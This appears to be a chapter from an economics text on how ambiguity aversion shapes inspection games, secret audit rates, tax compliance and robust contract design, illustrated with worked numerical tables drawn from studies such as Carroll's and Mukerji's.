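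The neo-additive rule shows how doubt changes these rates. Suppose one side, or both, is a pure pessimist with δ = 0.05, who puts 5 per cent of the weight on the worst thing the other could do. The table gives the equilibrium under ambiguity for each case.

| Who has doubts | Chance of inspection | Chance of cheating | Inspector's actual average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 10% | 10.0 |
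| Inspector only | 20% | 5% | 6.2 |
| Inspected party only | 16% | 10% | 10.0 |
| Both | 16% | 5% | 6.0 |

The inspector's doubts reduce the inspected party's cheating from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent without changing how often she inspects. If he still cheated 10 per cent of the time, she would inspect every time and he would stop. Her inspection rate stays at 20 per cent because it depends on his payoffs. His own doubts lower that rate, since she needs fewer inspections to keep his cheating in check. But if her doubts are large enough that δ exceeds 0.1, doubt alone is worse for her than the cost of an inspection, and she inspects every time even if she expects no cheating.

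Kim and Waller tested whether people follow this kind of logic, using a tax model that Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde published in 1986. Half the taxpayers had a high income. Some of these high earners could report a low income, while a computer reported honestly for the rest. An audit cost 10 and recovered 100 in tax and fines from a cheat. In equilibrium, auditors check half of all low reports regardless of how many taxpayers are willing to cheat, because when there are more potential cheats, each one under-reports less often.

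In Kim and Waller's experiment, the share of potential cheats varied between 25, 50 and 75 per cent over 20 rounds, and only some auditors knew it in advance. Kim and Waller split each auditor's audit rate into two parts, a direct response to the situation and a response to what she believed taxpayers would do. Among auditors who knew the share, the direct part was higher when the share was higher, although the equilibrium audit rate does not depend on the share. The direct part was also higher among auditors who did not know the share than among those who did. But the auditors who did not know it wrongly believed that taxpayers would expect more audits from an uncertain auditor, and this belief lowered the second part of their rate.

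The higher direct response is not good evidence of ambiguity aversion. An audit is a gamble in this game, as it was for the tax office above, so a maxmin auditor would audit less when she knew less. The uninformed auditors also knew that the three shares were equally likely, so they faced risk about the share rather than ambiguity.

### Keeping the inspection rate secret

If the inspected party knows that the chance of inspection is 0.15, he cheats, for an average gain of 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 2.5. If he knows only that the chance is between 0.05 and 0.25, an expected-utility party who uses the midpoint still cheats. A maxmin party assumes it is 0.25, which would make cheating lose him 2.5 on average, so he complies. An inspector who faces maxmin parties can therefore gain by hiding how often she inspects, much as someone might gain from a deliberately vague contract.

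Lang and Wambach (2008), in *The fog of fraud*, apply this idea to insurance claims. If an insurer audits a share *p* of claims without announcing it, a customer considers every rate from (1 − A)*p* to (1 − A)*p* + A possible, where A combines the amount of ambiguity with her aversion to it. If *p′* is the announced rate that would just deter her, the secret rate that does so is lower:

secret rate = (*p′* − A) / (1 − A)

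With the numbers above, *p′* is 0.2. If A is 0.1, a secret rate of about 11 per cent is enough. For every 100 parties, the inspector spends about 110 on inspections instead of 200. Lang and Wambach show that secrecy also helps if customers follow the smooth rule.

Secrecy also solves a credibility problem. Customers may not believe an announced audit rate of 20 per cent, because once it had deterred everyone, the insurer would save money by skipping the audits. Insurers could ask an industry association to verify their rates, but few publish anything. One insurance executive told Lang and Wambach that detailed data on the fight against fraud might encourage more customers to attempt it.

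The weakness of this strategy is that people can reason about why the inspector is silent. Calford and DeAngelo (2022), in *Ambiguity and enforcement*, make this argument about an inspector who wants to prevent violations and could reveal her inspection rate. She never needs to inspect more than 20 per cent of the time, because announcing that rate is enough to deter violations. A party who realises this concludes that a secret rate is no higher than 20 per cent and may cheat, so the inspector does better to announce her rate. He can still treat any rate from 0.05 to 0.25 as possible only if he does not reason this way, or if he is unsure about something else, such as what inspections cost her.

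Lang and Wambach's model uses the second possibility. Customers don't know whether an insurer's audits are cheap or expensive, and they differ in how much they dislike not knowing. But the customers who cheat are the ones who mind ambiguity least, so insurers have to set their audits with them in mind. Suppose one customer in ten has a real loss, a claim pays 1,000, a cheap audit costs 100 and the insurer keeps none of the fines. In one of the model's equilibria, about 1.2 per cent of customers without a loss file false claims. If it takes an audit rate of 20 per cent to deter people who are neutral to ambiguity, insurers audit 19.8 per cent of claims on average, even if some customers are extremely averse to ambiguity. Ambiguity therefore saves insurers very little when fraud is already rare.

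### Taxpayers who like not knowing

Some people respond to a secret audit rate by cheating more. In *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*, Snow and Warren (2005) model a taxpayer who chooses how much income to hide. Her beliefs about the chance of an audit are right on average, but her attitude to ambiguity distorts the number she acts on. In a simple version of this distortion, she moves her estimate up or down by a multiple of the standard deviation of her beliefs. If she thinks 0.05 and 0.25 are equally likely, her average is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.10. With a multiple of one half, she acts on 0.20 if she is ambiguity averse and 0.10 if she is ambiguity loving.

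Snow and Warren prove that more ambiguity about audits makes ambiguity-averse taxpayers hide less income and ambiguity-loving ones hide more. The added ambiguity has no effect on taxpayers who are neutral towards it. The effect of secrecy about audits therefore depends on how many taxpayers are of each kind and how strongly each kind reacts.

The US Internal Revenue Service audited fewer than 0.6 per cent of individual returns in 2002, so the most relevant evidence concerns unlikely losses. Snow and Warren cite two experiments in which people faced a loss with a true probability of 0.001.

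| Experiment | Ambiguity averse | Neutral | Ambiguity loving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einhorn and Hogarth (1986) | three quarters | 20% | 5% |
| Kivi and Shogren (2002) | nearly two thirds | 30% | 9% |

These shares support the case for secrecy much more strongly than the ones Ivanov found in games, where ambiguity lovers outnumbered ambiguity-averse players. But Snow and Warren also cite studies that fit a single curve to everyone's choices, which imply that the typical person is ambiguity loving about unlikely losses. Snow and Warren conclude that ambiguity lovers are probably a minority but could still evade enough extra tax to cancel the gain from everyone else.

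Experiments on taxes themselves tend to support secrecy about audits. In one by James Alm and colleagues, which Snow and Warren describe, uncertainty about audits raised compliance when people believed their evasion would not affect government spending. Many taxpayers also overestimate their chance of an audit. This may reflect ambiguity aversion, but an expected-utility taxpayer who overestimates the audit rate would also hide less income, and publishing the true rate would correct her mistake.

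Secrecy also harms the taxpayers it works on, because they dislike the ambiguity. If secrecy raised enough revenue, the government could compensate them with a lower tax rate. But the government cannot tell who is averse to ambiguity, so taxpayers who like ambiguity would also get the lower rate, even though they already benefit from secrecy.

### Hidden and visible police

In an experiment with 182 students at Purdue University, Calford and DeAngelo studied whether an enforcer should reveal her plans. An officer divided monitoring between two roads, and a driver could speed on either road or not speed at all. The students knew these roles as supervisor and worker, to keep their views about the police from affecting their choices. Speeding on a road earned the driver 90 points minus 100 times the monitoring rate there, and not speeding earned 50, so speeding was worthwhile when the rate was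 below 0.4. The driver always knew the total amount of monitoring but learned how it was divided only if the officer revealed this. Ambiguity could therefore remain even if the driver reasoned about the officer's motives.

In some rounds, each officer earned more when the driver did not speed. In others, she earned more by catching speeding drivers, so she wanted drivers to speed. In theory, the best policy depends on both the officer's aim and the driver's attitude.

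| Driver's attitude to uncertainty | Officer wants to prevent speeding | Officer wants to collect fines |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | hide the division | reveal it |
| Seeking | reveal it | hide it |

In a second version, the driver won 100 points with the corresponding probability instead of receiving the average for certain. A driver who knew the division then faced only risk. If drivers follow expected utility when they know the probabilities, any change in their behaviour when the officer hid the division should reflect their attitude to ambiguity. Calford and DeAngelo inferred attitudes from this comparison rather than measuring them separately, because people's attitudes in games often differ from their attitudes in urn problems. The percentages below follow from their estimates for an officer who monitors both roads equally.

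| Monitoring rate on each road | Not speeding, certain points, revealed | Not speeding, certain points, hidden | Not speeding, chance of winning, revealed | Not speeding, chance of winning, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 6% | 22% |
| 0.4 | 47% | 46% | 34% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 48% |

Hiding the division made drivers more cautious when monitoring was light, as ambiguity aversion predicts, but bolder when it was heavy. An officer who wants to prevent speeding needs a monitoring rate slightly above 0.4, where secrecy encourages some drivers to speed. An officer who wants fines needs a rate slightly below 0.4, where secrecy deters some drivers from speeding. Revealing the division was therefore the better policy for either aim. Officers who could choose revealed it in 74 per cent of rounds when they wanted prevention and in about 65 per cent when they wanted fines.

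Calford and DeAngelo suggest that the same driver might be ambiguity-averse when speeding looks better than the safe choice and ambiguity-seeking when it looks worse, or that some drivers might always be averse and others always seeking. Under light monitoring, neutral drivers speed, so only averse drivers can behave differently from them. Under heavy monitoring, neutral drivers don't speed, so only seeking drivers can. If the second explanation is right, an inspector who already deters most people has to worry about the few who like ambiguity, whatever the average person's attitude.

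A simpler explanation is that people may choose less consistently when they have no information, which would pull both percentages towards one half. Calford and DeAngelo answer that the curves for hidden and revealed monitoring should then cross where half of drivers speed. In the version with a chance of winning, they cross at a rate of 0.4, where only about a third of drivers choose not to speed. But a driver who thinks she can guess which road has less monitoring would also speed more under heavy monitoring, even if she doesn't like ambiguity.

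Police have reasons to hide or announce their positions that do not involve ambiguity attitudes. Calford and DeAngelo cite an argument by Edward Lazear, which the inspection example can illustrate. Suppose an inspector is responsible for ten sites and can visit only one. If she keeps her choice secret, each site has a 0.1 chance of a visit and all ten cheat, but if she announces it, at least one site complies. If she can visit three, secrecy gives each site a 0.3 chance and all ten comply, while an announcement leaves seven free to cheat. Expected-utility parties behave this way, so an inspector who keeps her plans secret need not be exploiting ambiguity aversion.

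Field evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Across 1,606 US cities, police departments that depended more on fines used fewer unmarked cars. The theory predicts this if drivers are uncertainty averse, but Calford and DeAngelo warn that cities differ in many other ways. They also cite research by Lacey and colleagues, which found that almost 900 well-advertised checkpoints in Tennessee cut fatal drunk-driving crashes by over 20 per cent. The comparison was with places that had no checkpoints, so it does not show that secret checkpoints would have done worse.

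*Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* points out that auditors usually concentrate on the accounts most likely to be wrong, so managers can misstate the ones that look safe. Auditors in the experiment did not naturally allow for this. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes research suggesting that auditors may prevent fraud by signalling how they plan to conduct a strategic audit. The two findings are compatible if managers learn that the auditor anticipates their tricks but not which accounts she will check.

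### Inspection that a worst-case seller cannot use

An inspection can also deter lies about what something is worth. Bayrak and Bichler (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*, consider a seller whose buyer knows his own valuation, such as a company selling a franchise to someone who knows the local market. The buyer pays his bid as a deposit. After the sale, the seller learns at no cost what the franchise is worth to him and returns part of the deposit if he bid truthfully.

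Inspection helps the seller a great deal if she knows the odds. Bayrak and Bichler cite a calculation by Alaei and colleagues for a buyer whose valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 on average, while the best scheme with inspection earns about 0.38.

Suppose instead that she knows only that the valuation is between 20 and 100, and that she follows the maxmin rule. In the worst case, the buyer values the franchise at 20. No scheme can then earn her more than 20, because he would refuse any scheme that did. She can secure 20 by charging a fixed price of 20, which every buyer accepts. Even free inspection cannot raise her worst-case earnings, so she would not pay for it.

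If the seller also knows a minimum for the buyer's average valuation, the worst case is less extreme and inspection raises her guaranteed payoff. Inspection can also help if she knows only the range but minimises her greatest possible regret, the gap between what she earns and what she could have earned with full knowledge. Inspection therefore fails because very poor information is combined with the maxmin rule, and a seller with only one of the two may still use it.

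### The cost of being watched

Besides costing money, inspections can change how a partner feels about the person who orders them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let a principal decide whether to impose a minimum on what an agent would do for her, and the agent then chose how much to do. Most agents did less for a principal who imposed the minimum, and many of these agents described it as a sign of distrust. The overall effect did not rise or fall steadily with the size of the minimum, because a minimum also forces the least willing agents to do more.

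In the terms used here, Falk and Kosfeld's principals used a constraint, not monitoring, because they removed some of the agent's choices but observed nothing extra. A partner may resent monitoring either more or less than a constraint. The principal often cannot know which in advance, and this adds to the ambiguity she faces.

In the running example, both the maxmin player and the expected-utility player, who uses the midpoint, would pay up to 18 for a monitor that reveals whether their partner will deliver. Suppose the partner now notices the monitor and may resent it, so that his chance of delivering falls by between 0 and 0.3. The expected-utility player assumes a fall of 0.15 and would still pay up to 9. The maxmin player assumes the full 0.3, which means that in her worst case the partner never delivers, so she would pay nothing. Her aversion to ambiguity now makes her monitor less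 than the expected-utility player does.

Examples like this one and the tax office's rule out any general theorem that ambiguity aversion leads to more monitoring. A narrower result holds for a single decision. If inspecting has a known cost and not inspecting exposes the inspector to ambiguity, greater aversion with the same beliefs can only move her towards inspecting, because it lowers the value of not inspecting and leaves the value of inspecting unchanged. If inspecting is the ambiguous option, greater aversion can only move her away from it. This result does not determine how often she will inspect in equilibrium, where the other party adjusts his cheating to her caution.

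## Paying an agent whose options are unknown

A principal can give an agent a reason to do the job well by paying for results instead of inspecting his work. But the right payment depends on what else the agent could do, and a manager who hires a salesman may know one good way to do the job without knowing which shortcuts he could take. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) examines what such a principal should offer if she follows the maxmin rule.

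### What a share of output guarantees

Suppose the principal knows that the agent has an action with expected output *y* and effort cost *c*. He may have other actions she doesn't know about. He knows all his options and picks the one that pays him most after effort costs. Both care only about expected amounts of money, and the agent never has to pay the principal, however bad the result.

If she offers him a share α of output, the known action would earn him α*y* − *c* on average. He takes a different action, with expected output *y′* and cost *c′*, only if it earns him at least as much:

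α*y′* − *c′* ≥ α*y* − *c*

No action costs less than zero, so α*y′* must be at least α*y* − *c*. Dividing by α shows that expected output is at least *y* − *c*/α whatever he does. The principal keeps the rest of the output, so she can count on:

guarantee = (1 − α)(*y* − *c*/α)

Suppose the known action always produces 100 and costs the agent 25. If he receives half the output, he earns 25 after that cost. The worst case for the principal is that he also has an action that costs him nothing and produces slightly more than 50 on average. He prefers that action, and she is left with about 25.

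| Agent's share | Her payoff if he takes the known action | Lowest expected output he might choose | Her guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 58.3 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 25 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

A larger share makes the agent care more about output but leaves less of it for the principal. The guarantee is highest when α is the square root of *c*/*y*, which is one half here. If the principal were sure that the agent had no other productive action, she would offer him only 25 per cent, just enough to cover his effort, so her fear of unknown actions doubles his share.

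A small bonus leaves the principal with more than a half share would if the agent takes the known action, but it can leave her with very little if he has other options. If he gets 26 for producing 100 and nothing otherwise, the known action leaves her with 74 but earns him only 1 after costs. He would earn more from a free action that produces 100 with a probability slightly above 1 in 26 and nothing otherwise, and she would then get less than 3 on average.

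An expected-utility principal might still choose the bonus. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent has a free action that produces 100 in 40 per cent of cases. The bonus of 26 then earns her 65 on average, while the half share earns her 50. If she thought the chance was 60 per cent, she would raise the bonus to about 42, enough to make the agent prefer the known action. She sets the bonus with a particular shortcut in mind, whereas the maxmin principal needs a contract that works against every possible shortcut.

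### Why other contracts guarantee no more

In this example, a bonus of 50 guarantees as much as the half share. The known action earns the agent 25 under either contract, so he switches only to an action that produces 100 at least half the time. The two contracts tie because the known action always produces exactly 100.

The contracts no longer tie when output varies. Suppose the known action still costs 25 but produces nothing a quarter of the time, 100 half the time and 200 a quarter of the time. The average is still 100, so the half share still guarantees the principal 25. With a bonus of 60 for any output of 100 or more, the known action earns the agent 0.75 × 60 − 25 = 20. A free action that produces 100 slightly more than a third of the time, and nothing otherwise, would earn him more. It would leave the principal 40 each time it succeeded, so the bonus guarantees an average of only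 about 13.

Carroll's proof shows how to improve a contract like this. Under the bonus, the principal keeps at least 40 for every 60 she pays. The agent can always expect at least 20 by taking the known action, so her guarantee is two thirds of that, or about 13. If she replaces the bonus with a 60 per cent share, she still keeps 40 for every 60 she pays, and she never pays less than before. But the known action now earns the agent 35, because he gets 120 when output is 200, so her guarantee rises to two thirds of 35, or about 23. The extra pay for an output of 200 makes the known action more attractive to him, and it costs her nothing in the worst case, where that output never occurs. Lowering the share to one half then raises her guarantee to 25.

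The same method works for any contract that guarantees her something. On a graph of pay against output, she can draw a straight line that never falls below the contract and gives her at least as good a guarantee. If the line includes a fixed payment on top of the share, she can drop it, because it doesn't affect which action the agent prefers. So at least one of the best contracts is always linear. Carroll also proves that every best contract is linear if every known action, other than doing nothing, could produce every possible level of output.

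### What the result depends on

Carroll's result holds even if the principal thinks the agent has at most one unknown action, as long as that action could be almost anything. If she knew all his actions, the best contract would usually not be linear. For example, if he could only work or shirk, she would pay him only for the output that was the strongest sign of work.

The result also requires that the agent never pays the principal. Otherwise the principal could sell him the job for 75 and let him keep all the output. He would break even with the known action, and she would have 75 whatever he did.

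The principal's guarantee shrinks if the agent might gain something from neglecting the job, such as time for other paid work. If he could gain up to 30 this way, the best share to pay him in the example rises to 74 per cent and guarantees her less than 7. If he could gain 75 or more, no contract guarantees her anything. Carroll says his model does not suit cases where an agent might be able to steal all the output.

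Finally, the principal must trust her figures for how likely the action she knows is to produce each output and what it costs the agent. She is ignorant only of what else he could do.

### Paying for what a monitor records

Carroll also considered a principal who observes things besides output and knows something about what they cost the agent. The best contract then pays a fixed amount plus a fixed rate for each relevant quantity she observes.

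Suppose the principal can see a log of the agent's hours. The known action takes 25 hours, and she knows that every recorded hour costs him at least 1. She pays him 1 for each hour, plus 10 per cent of the output that remains after that pay. The known action then earns him 7.5 after costs. His hourly pay never exceeds what the hours cost him, so he will choose another action only if its output exceeds the pay for its hours by at least 75 on average. The principal keeps 90 per cent of this difference, which guarantees her 67.5. Without the log she could guarantee only 25, so she would pay up to 42.5 for it. As she lowers his share from 10 per cent towards zero, her guarantee approaches 75, the known action's output minus its cost.

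But the log is useful only if the agent cannot fake it cheaply. If he can record hours without working them, he could log 25 hours, produce nothing and collect 22.5 from her. In standard contract theory, a signal is worth paying for if it carries extra information about the agent's action. For Carroll's principal, the signal must also carry information about the action's minimum cost. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that if she observes several kinds of output but knows no minimum cost for them, she does best by basing pay only on what the outputs are worth to her.

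A maxmin principal may therefore value monitoring highly even though she pays for results. Monitoring adds a term to her contract, but each term is still a fixed rate.

### Doubts about results, effort and cash flow

In other models, the principal knows the agent's possible actions but is unsure of something else, such as what each action will produce. In Dumav and Khan's *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts* (2019), both the principal and the agent face this ambiguity, though the agent may know more. Each judges a contract by their own worst case. Linear contracts are again optimal, but for a different reason, which is that the two parties' worst cases may differ under other contracts.

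For example, suppose an action produces 200 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and 100 otherwise. If the principal offers a bonus of 120 for an output of 200, the agent fears that the probability is 0.2, which would give him 24 on average. The principal keeps 80 when output is 200 and 100 when it is 100, so she fears that the probability is 0.6, which would give her 88 on average. If she instead offers him 20 per cent of output, both fear that the probability is 0.2, which would give him 24 and her 96. Her worst case is 8 lower with the bonus because she and the agent fear different probabilities, which cannot both be true.

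Szydlowski (2012), in *Ambiguity in Dynamic Contracts*, studies a firm that doesn't know its manager's cost of effort, which can change over time. If the cost could be anything from 15 to 35, the firm must always tie his pay to performance as strongly as a cost of 35 would require, because a weaker link might lead him to shirk.

The total pay the firm promises the agent depends on his record. After good performance, the worst case for the firm is that he finds effort hard, so it pays him more than it would without ambiguity. After poor performance, the worst case is that he finds effort easy, so his promised pay recovers more slowly and he is more likely to lose his job. If he actually finds effort hard, the threat of dismissal can make him work less, since he may not be there to collect his reward. Szydlowski shows that the firm can implement this contract with a fixed share of equity, but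 it also needs debt whose payments vary with performance.

*Robust Contracts in Continuous Time* (Miao and Rivera, 2016) derives a more elaborate contract. Investors hire a manager who can either work or shirk. The manager trusts the model of the project's cash flow, but the investors don't fully trust it, so they plan for pessimistic alternatives that are not too far from it. Without this ambiguity, they would expose him to just enough of the project's ups and downs to keep him working. Ambiguity makes them want to pass more of the uncertainty on to him, but losses could then force them to close the project. They therefore pass on the extra uncertainty only when his promised future pay is high enough to make closure unlikely.

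To carry out this contract, the firm needs a cash reserve, debt and shares. It pays ordinary dividends when the reserve reaches a certain level. When reserves are high, shareholders also put in more cash if the project does well and receive special dividends if it does badly. The special dividends and the extra cash are there only because the investors are averse to ambiguity, which makes the contract more complicated in this model.

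Carroll's principal needs to pay the agent a share of output because she worries that he could take almost any action. Miao and Rivera's investors know that their agent can only work or shirk, so they can tailor the contract to the one thing they are unsure about.

### Two agents

Dai and Toikka (2022) extended Carroll's model to teams. They assumed that the principal considers every way the agents might affect each other's work, and found that she should pay each agent a fixed share of what the team produces. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, explains that competition between the agents would be dangerous because one agent might have an action that makes the other less productive, which could leave the principal with nothing.

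Kambhampati considers a principal who knows more. She knows that her two agents work on separate tasks, cannot affect each other and have the same possible actions. Each agent either succeeds, which is worth 100 to her, or fails. The best contract is nonlinear and pays an agent more for success if the other also succeeds.

Suppose the known action costs each agent 25 and always succeeds. The principal could pay 50 for each success, which guarantees her 25 per agent, as before. She could instead pay each agent 50 if both succeed, and pay less for a success if only one does. An agent who expects the other to take the known action still expects 50 for success, so the known action remains as attractive. But if both take a shortcut that often fails, which is the case she fears, she saves money because it is more common for only one to succeed.

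However, each agent's reward now depends on how often the other succeeds. If one takes a slightly easier and less reliable action, the other has less reason to work hard and may choose an even easier one. With enough unknown actions, each a little easier than the last, both could end up choosing actions that are much easier and less reliable than the known one. The table applies Kambhampati's formula to this example.

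| Pay for success if the other agent fails | Lowest chance that each succeeds | Guarantee per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 40 | 47% | 26.1 |
| 25 | 41% | 26.8 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

Paying an agent moderately less when he alone succeeds slightly raises the principal's guaranteed payoff, but paying him nothing in that case eliminates it. Kambhampati proves that some contract of this kind always guarantees her more than the best contract that pays each agent only for his own results. A principal who knows more about her agents therefore writes a more complicated contract.

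She might do better still by asking the agents what they can do and comparing their answers, since both know the same list of possible actions. Kambhampati's model excludes this by letting pay depend only on who succeeded.

### Drawing the contract at random

Carroll proved that letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts would not raise the principal's guarantee. He suspected that choosing the contract at random would raise it, but left open how best to randomize.

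Randomising can help because the worst case under one contract may not be bad under another. Under the half share, the principal's worst case is that the agent has a free action that produces slightly more than 50. If she knew he had it, she could offer him a 1 per cent share. He would still take that action, and she would keep about 50 instead of 25.

Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that randomizing between two linear contracts guarantees the principal more than the best single one does, whenever that single contract pays the agent something. In the example, suppose a coin toss sets the agent's share at 50 or 30 per cent, and he sees the result before he acts. The 30 per cent share alone guarantees the principal less than 12, because he might have a free action that produces only 17. But her worst case under the 50 per cent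 share is that he has a free action that produces about 50, and he would then choose that action under the 30 per cent share too. She would get 25 with the 50 per cent share and 35 with the 30 per cent share, so the coin toss guarantees her an average of 30.

Kambhampati and colleagues worked out the best lottery over all possible contracts. In the example, this lottery draws a share between zero and 62 per cent, averaging about 36 per cent, and guarantees her 38.

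| Contract | Guarantee | Average payoff if the agent can only take the known action or do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 26 | 2.8 | 74 |
| Half share | 25 | 50 |
| Coin toss between 50% and 30% | 30 | 60 |
| Best lottery | 38 | 38 |

The coin toss is better than the half share in both columns. The best lottery guarantees more than the coin toss but earns less if the agent has no shortcuts, because about 30 per cent of the time it draws a share too small to cover the cost of the known action.

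The lottery's advantage grows with the cost of effort. If the known action costs 50 instead of 25, the best single share guarantees less than 9 and the best lottery guarantees almost 19. As the cost approaches the value of the output, the lottery's gain relative to the best single contract grows without limit.

The agent can benefit from the lottery too. Suppose the principal also knows that the agent has a free action that produces 31. Her best single contract pays him nothing and guarantees her 31. The lottery still guarantees her 38, and it gives him a share of the output.

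The lottery brings these gains only if the agent's options are fixed before the draw. Kambhampati notes that a principal may instead believe the worst case will adjust to whichever contract she draws, and then the lottery gains her nothing. This belief could be reasonable if the agent looks for shortcuts only after seeing his contract. If he brings a fixed set of skills and habits to the job, the lottery should help. Szydlowski ruled out lotteries only because they would have made his model too hard to solve.

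### Does robustness explain simple contracts?

Carroll's explanation for why contracts are linear still holds when the principal uses a lottery, which does better than a single contract. Kambhampati and colleagues show that any lottery over a limited number of contracts can be replaced with one over linear contracts that is at least as good, so the agent only ever needs to see a simple contract. But the principal has to draw the agent's share from a range, with carefully chosen probabilities. If firms chose contracts to maximise a worst-case guarantee, and believed that lotteries protected them, similar workers in the same firm would receive different shares at random. The theory therefore explains a single fixed share only if firms cannot use lotteries or don't expect them to help.

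The shape of the contract also depends on what the principal knows. In one of Carroll's examples, the principal knows that producing a given average output reliably costs more than producing it erratically. The best contract then includes a term for the square of output. Kambhampati and colleagues list several related models, by Nemanja Antić, Maxwell Rosenthal and others, in which the best single contract is not linear. Worst-case reasoning therefore leads to simple contracts under some kinds of ambiguity about the agent, but not all.

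Expected-utility principals may also have reasons to use linear contracts. In a 1998 model by Peter Diamond, the principal knows all the probabilities, but the agent can freely shift output between good and bad results as long as the average stays the same. Paying the agent a share of output is then one of several best contracts, because the agent cannot exploit it by gambling for a bonus. In a 1987 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an agent with a particular kind of risk aversion adjusts his effort over time, and the best contract pays a fixed amount plus a fixed share of the total. Holmström and Milgrom suspected that the real reason such contracts are popular is that they are robust, and that a standard model could not show this well.

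Carroll suggests that managers may settle for a contract that does reasonably well across a range of rough models, much as economists do when they simplify. He doesn't claim that managers solve his worst-case problem. A share is a natural choice for such a manager, because she can work out what it guarantees from a single action she knows about. On this reading, she may simply be unable to list everything an employee could do, and may have no particular dislike of ambiguity.

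The size of the agent's share could be better evidence of worst-case reasoning than the contract's form. In the example, a principal who fears unknown actions offers 50 per cent, while one who is sure there are none needs to offer only 25 per cent. But an outsider who sees a half share can't tell which principal offered it without knowing the agent's cost of effort. If that cost is 50, a principal who is sure there are no unknown actions would also have to offer half.

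## Why contract parties leave terms out or pay flat

Carroll's principal pays a share of output because she doesn't know what else the agent could do. The party who signs a contract may also face ambiguity, for example about whether the events that trigger a payment will happen. This too can make contracts simpler, but "simple" has several meanings. A simple contract may include few contingencies or none. It may pay flat, so that the agent earns much the same whatever happens, or it may be linear.

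| Contract | Pay if output is 0 | Pay if output is 100 | Pay if output is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wage plus a bonus | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Half of output | 0 | 50 | 100 |

An argument for one kind of simplicity can be an argument against another. The half share is linear, but it is the least flat of these contracts and pays a different amount for every output. The bonus isn't linear, though it depends on a single yes-or-no fact.

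### Two firms that fear different events

In *Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Contractual Form*, Mukerji (1998) used ambiguity aversion to explain why firms leave terms out of contracts. He studied the hold-up problem, in which two firms must each invest in something useful only in their dealings with each other. Once a firm has invested, its partner can bargain for part of the gains, so each may invest too little. If a court cannot verify the investments, a contract can reward them only indirectly, through payments that depend on later events.

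A small example shows how ambiguity aversion can make such a contract fail. A supplier and a manufacturer are developing a product with two possible designs, exactly one of which will work. Design A needs an investment by the supplier, design B needs one by the manufacturer, and each investment costs 40. If the firm responsible for the working design has invested, the two firms earn 100 together. Otherwise the product fails, and a court cannot tell whose investment was missing. If both invest, they are certain to make a joint profit of 20, but they know only that the probability that design A works is between 0.3 and 0.7.

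The table gives the supplier's payoff if the manufacturer invests. The manufacturer faces the same numbers with the designs reversed.

| Division of the 100 | Expected utility: invests | Expected utility: doesn't invest | Maxmin: invests | Maxmin: doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each | 10 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 75 to the firm whose design works | 10 | 12.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| All to the firm whose design works | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

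Expected-utility firms that use the midpoint, 0.5, can solve the problem by giving everything to the firm whose design works, but no division solves it for maxmin firms. The supplier will invest only if 0.3 times its pay when A works plus 0.4 times its pay when B works is at least 40. The manufacturer has the same condition, with A and B swapped. Together they need 80, but divisions that favour the firm whose design works provide at most 70, and divisions that favour the other firm do worse. Fines for failure don't help, because one firm pays them to the other.

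One design is sure to work, so the product as a whole involves no ambiguity. The contract creates ambiguity by giving the firms claims on different events. If the winner takes all, each firm counts on only 30, which leaves 40 of the certain 100 uncounted. An even split avoids this loss but gives neither firm enough reason to invest.

Without a contract, the firms would bargain over the 100 afterwards and split it evenly, so neither would invest. The best contract does no better, so they lose nothing by leaving the terms out. This explanation doesn't require the terms to be hard to foresee, enforce or write down. However, it only explains why the firms would be indifferent to a detailed contract, so a small drafting cost may still be needed to make them prefer to go without one.

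Shared pessimism cannot produce the same result. If both firms used a single estimate of 0.35 for design A, they could find payments and fines that made both invest. Expected-utility firms would fail to find such terms only if they disagreed and each thought the other's design was more likely to work. The ambiguity also has to be large. If the range were 0.4 to 0.6, each firm would value the winner-takes-all contract at 40, just enough to cover its investment.

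Where a contract fails, one firm taking over the other (vertical integration) can improve efficiency in Mukerji's model, as Ryall and Sampson (2015) note in *Contract structure for joint production*. In the example, an owner of both firms who could order both investments would be certain of the 100 and would make them.

### Contractors who want their costs covered

Some contracts keep the contingencies but make the agent's earnings depend less on them. A fixed-price contract makes the contractor bear every cost overrun and lets it keep every saving. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, so the contractor has little reason to cut them. Strategic Finance's *Pricing Your Outsourcing Contract in Uncertainty* illustrates the choice with GE Aviation, which hired Accenture in 2012 to help airlines predict and prevent disruptions.

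Mukerji (2003), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Cost-Plus Procurement Contracts*, asked how ambiguity about costs affects this choice. Suppose a job costs 100 on average before any savings. The contractor can save up to 20, but each extra unit saved takes more effort, and the effort for the last unit is worth as much as the unit itself. The buyer trusts the estimate of 100, but the contractor thinks the average could lie anywhere in a range around it and accepts the job only if the pay covers the worst case in that range.

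| Contractor's range for the average cost | Share of costs it should bear | Amount it saves | Buyer's average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% (fixed price) | 20 | 90 |
| 95 to 105 | 75% | 15 | 94.4 |
| 90 to 110 | 50% | 10 | 97.5 |
| 80 to 120 | 0% (cost-plus) | 0 | 100 |

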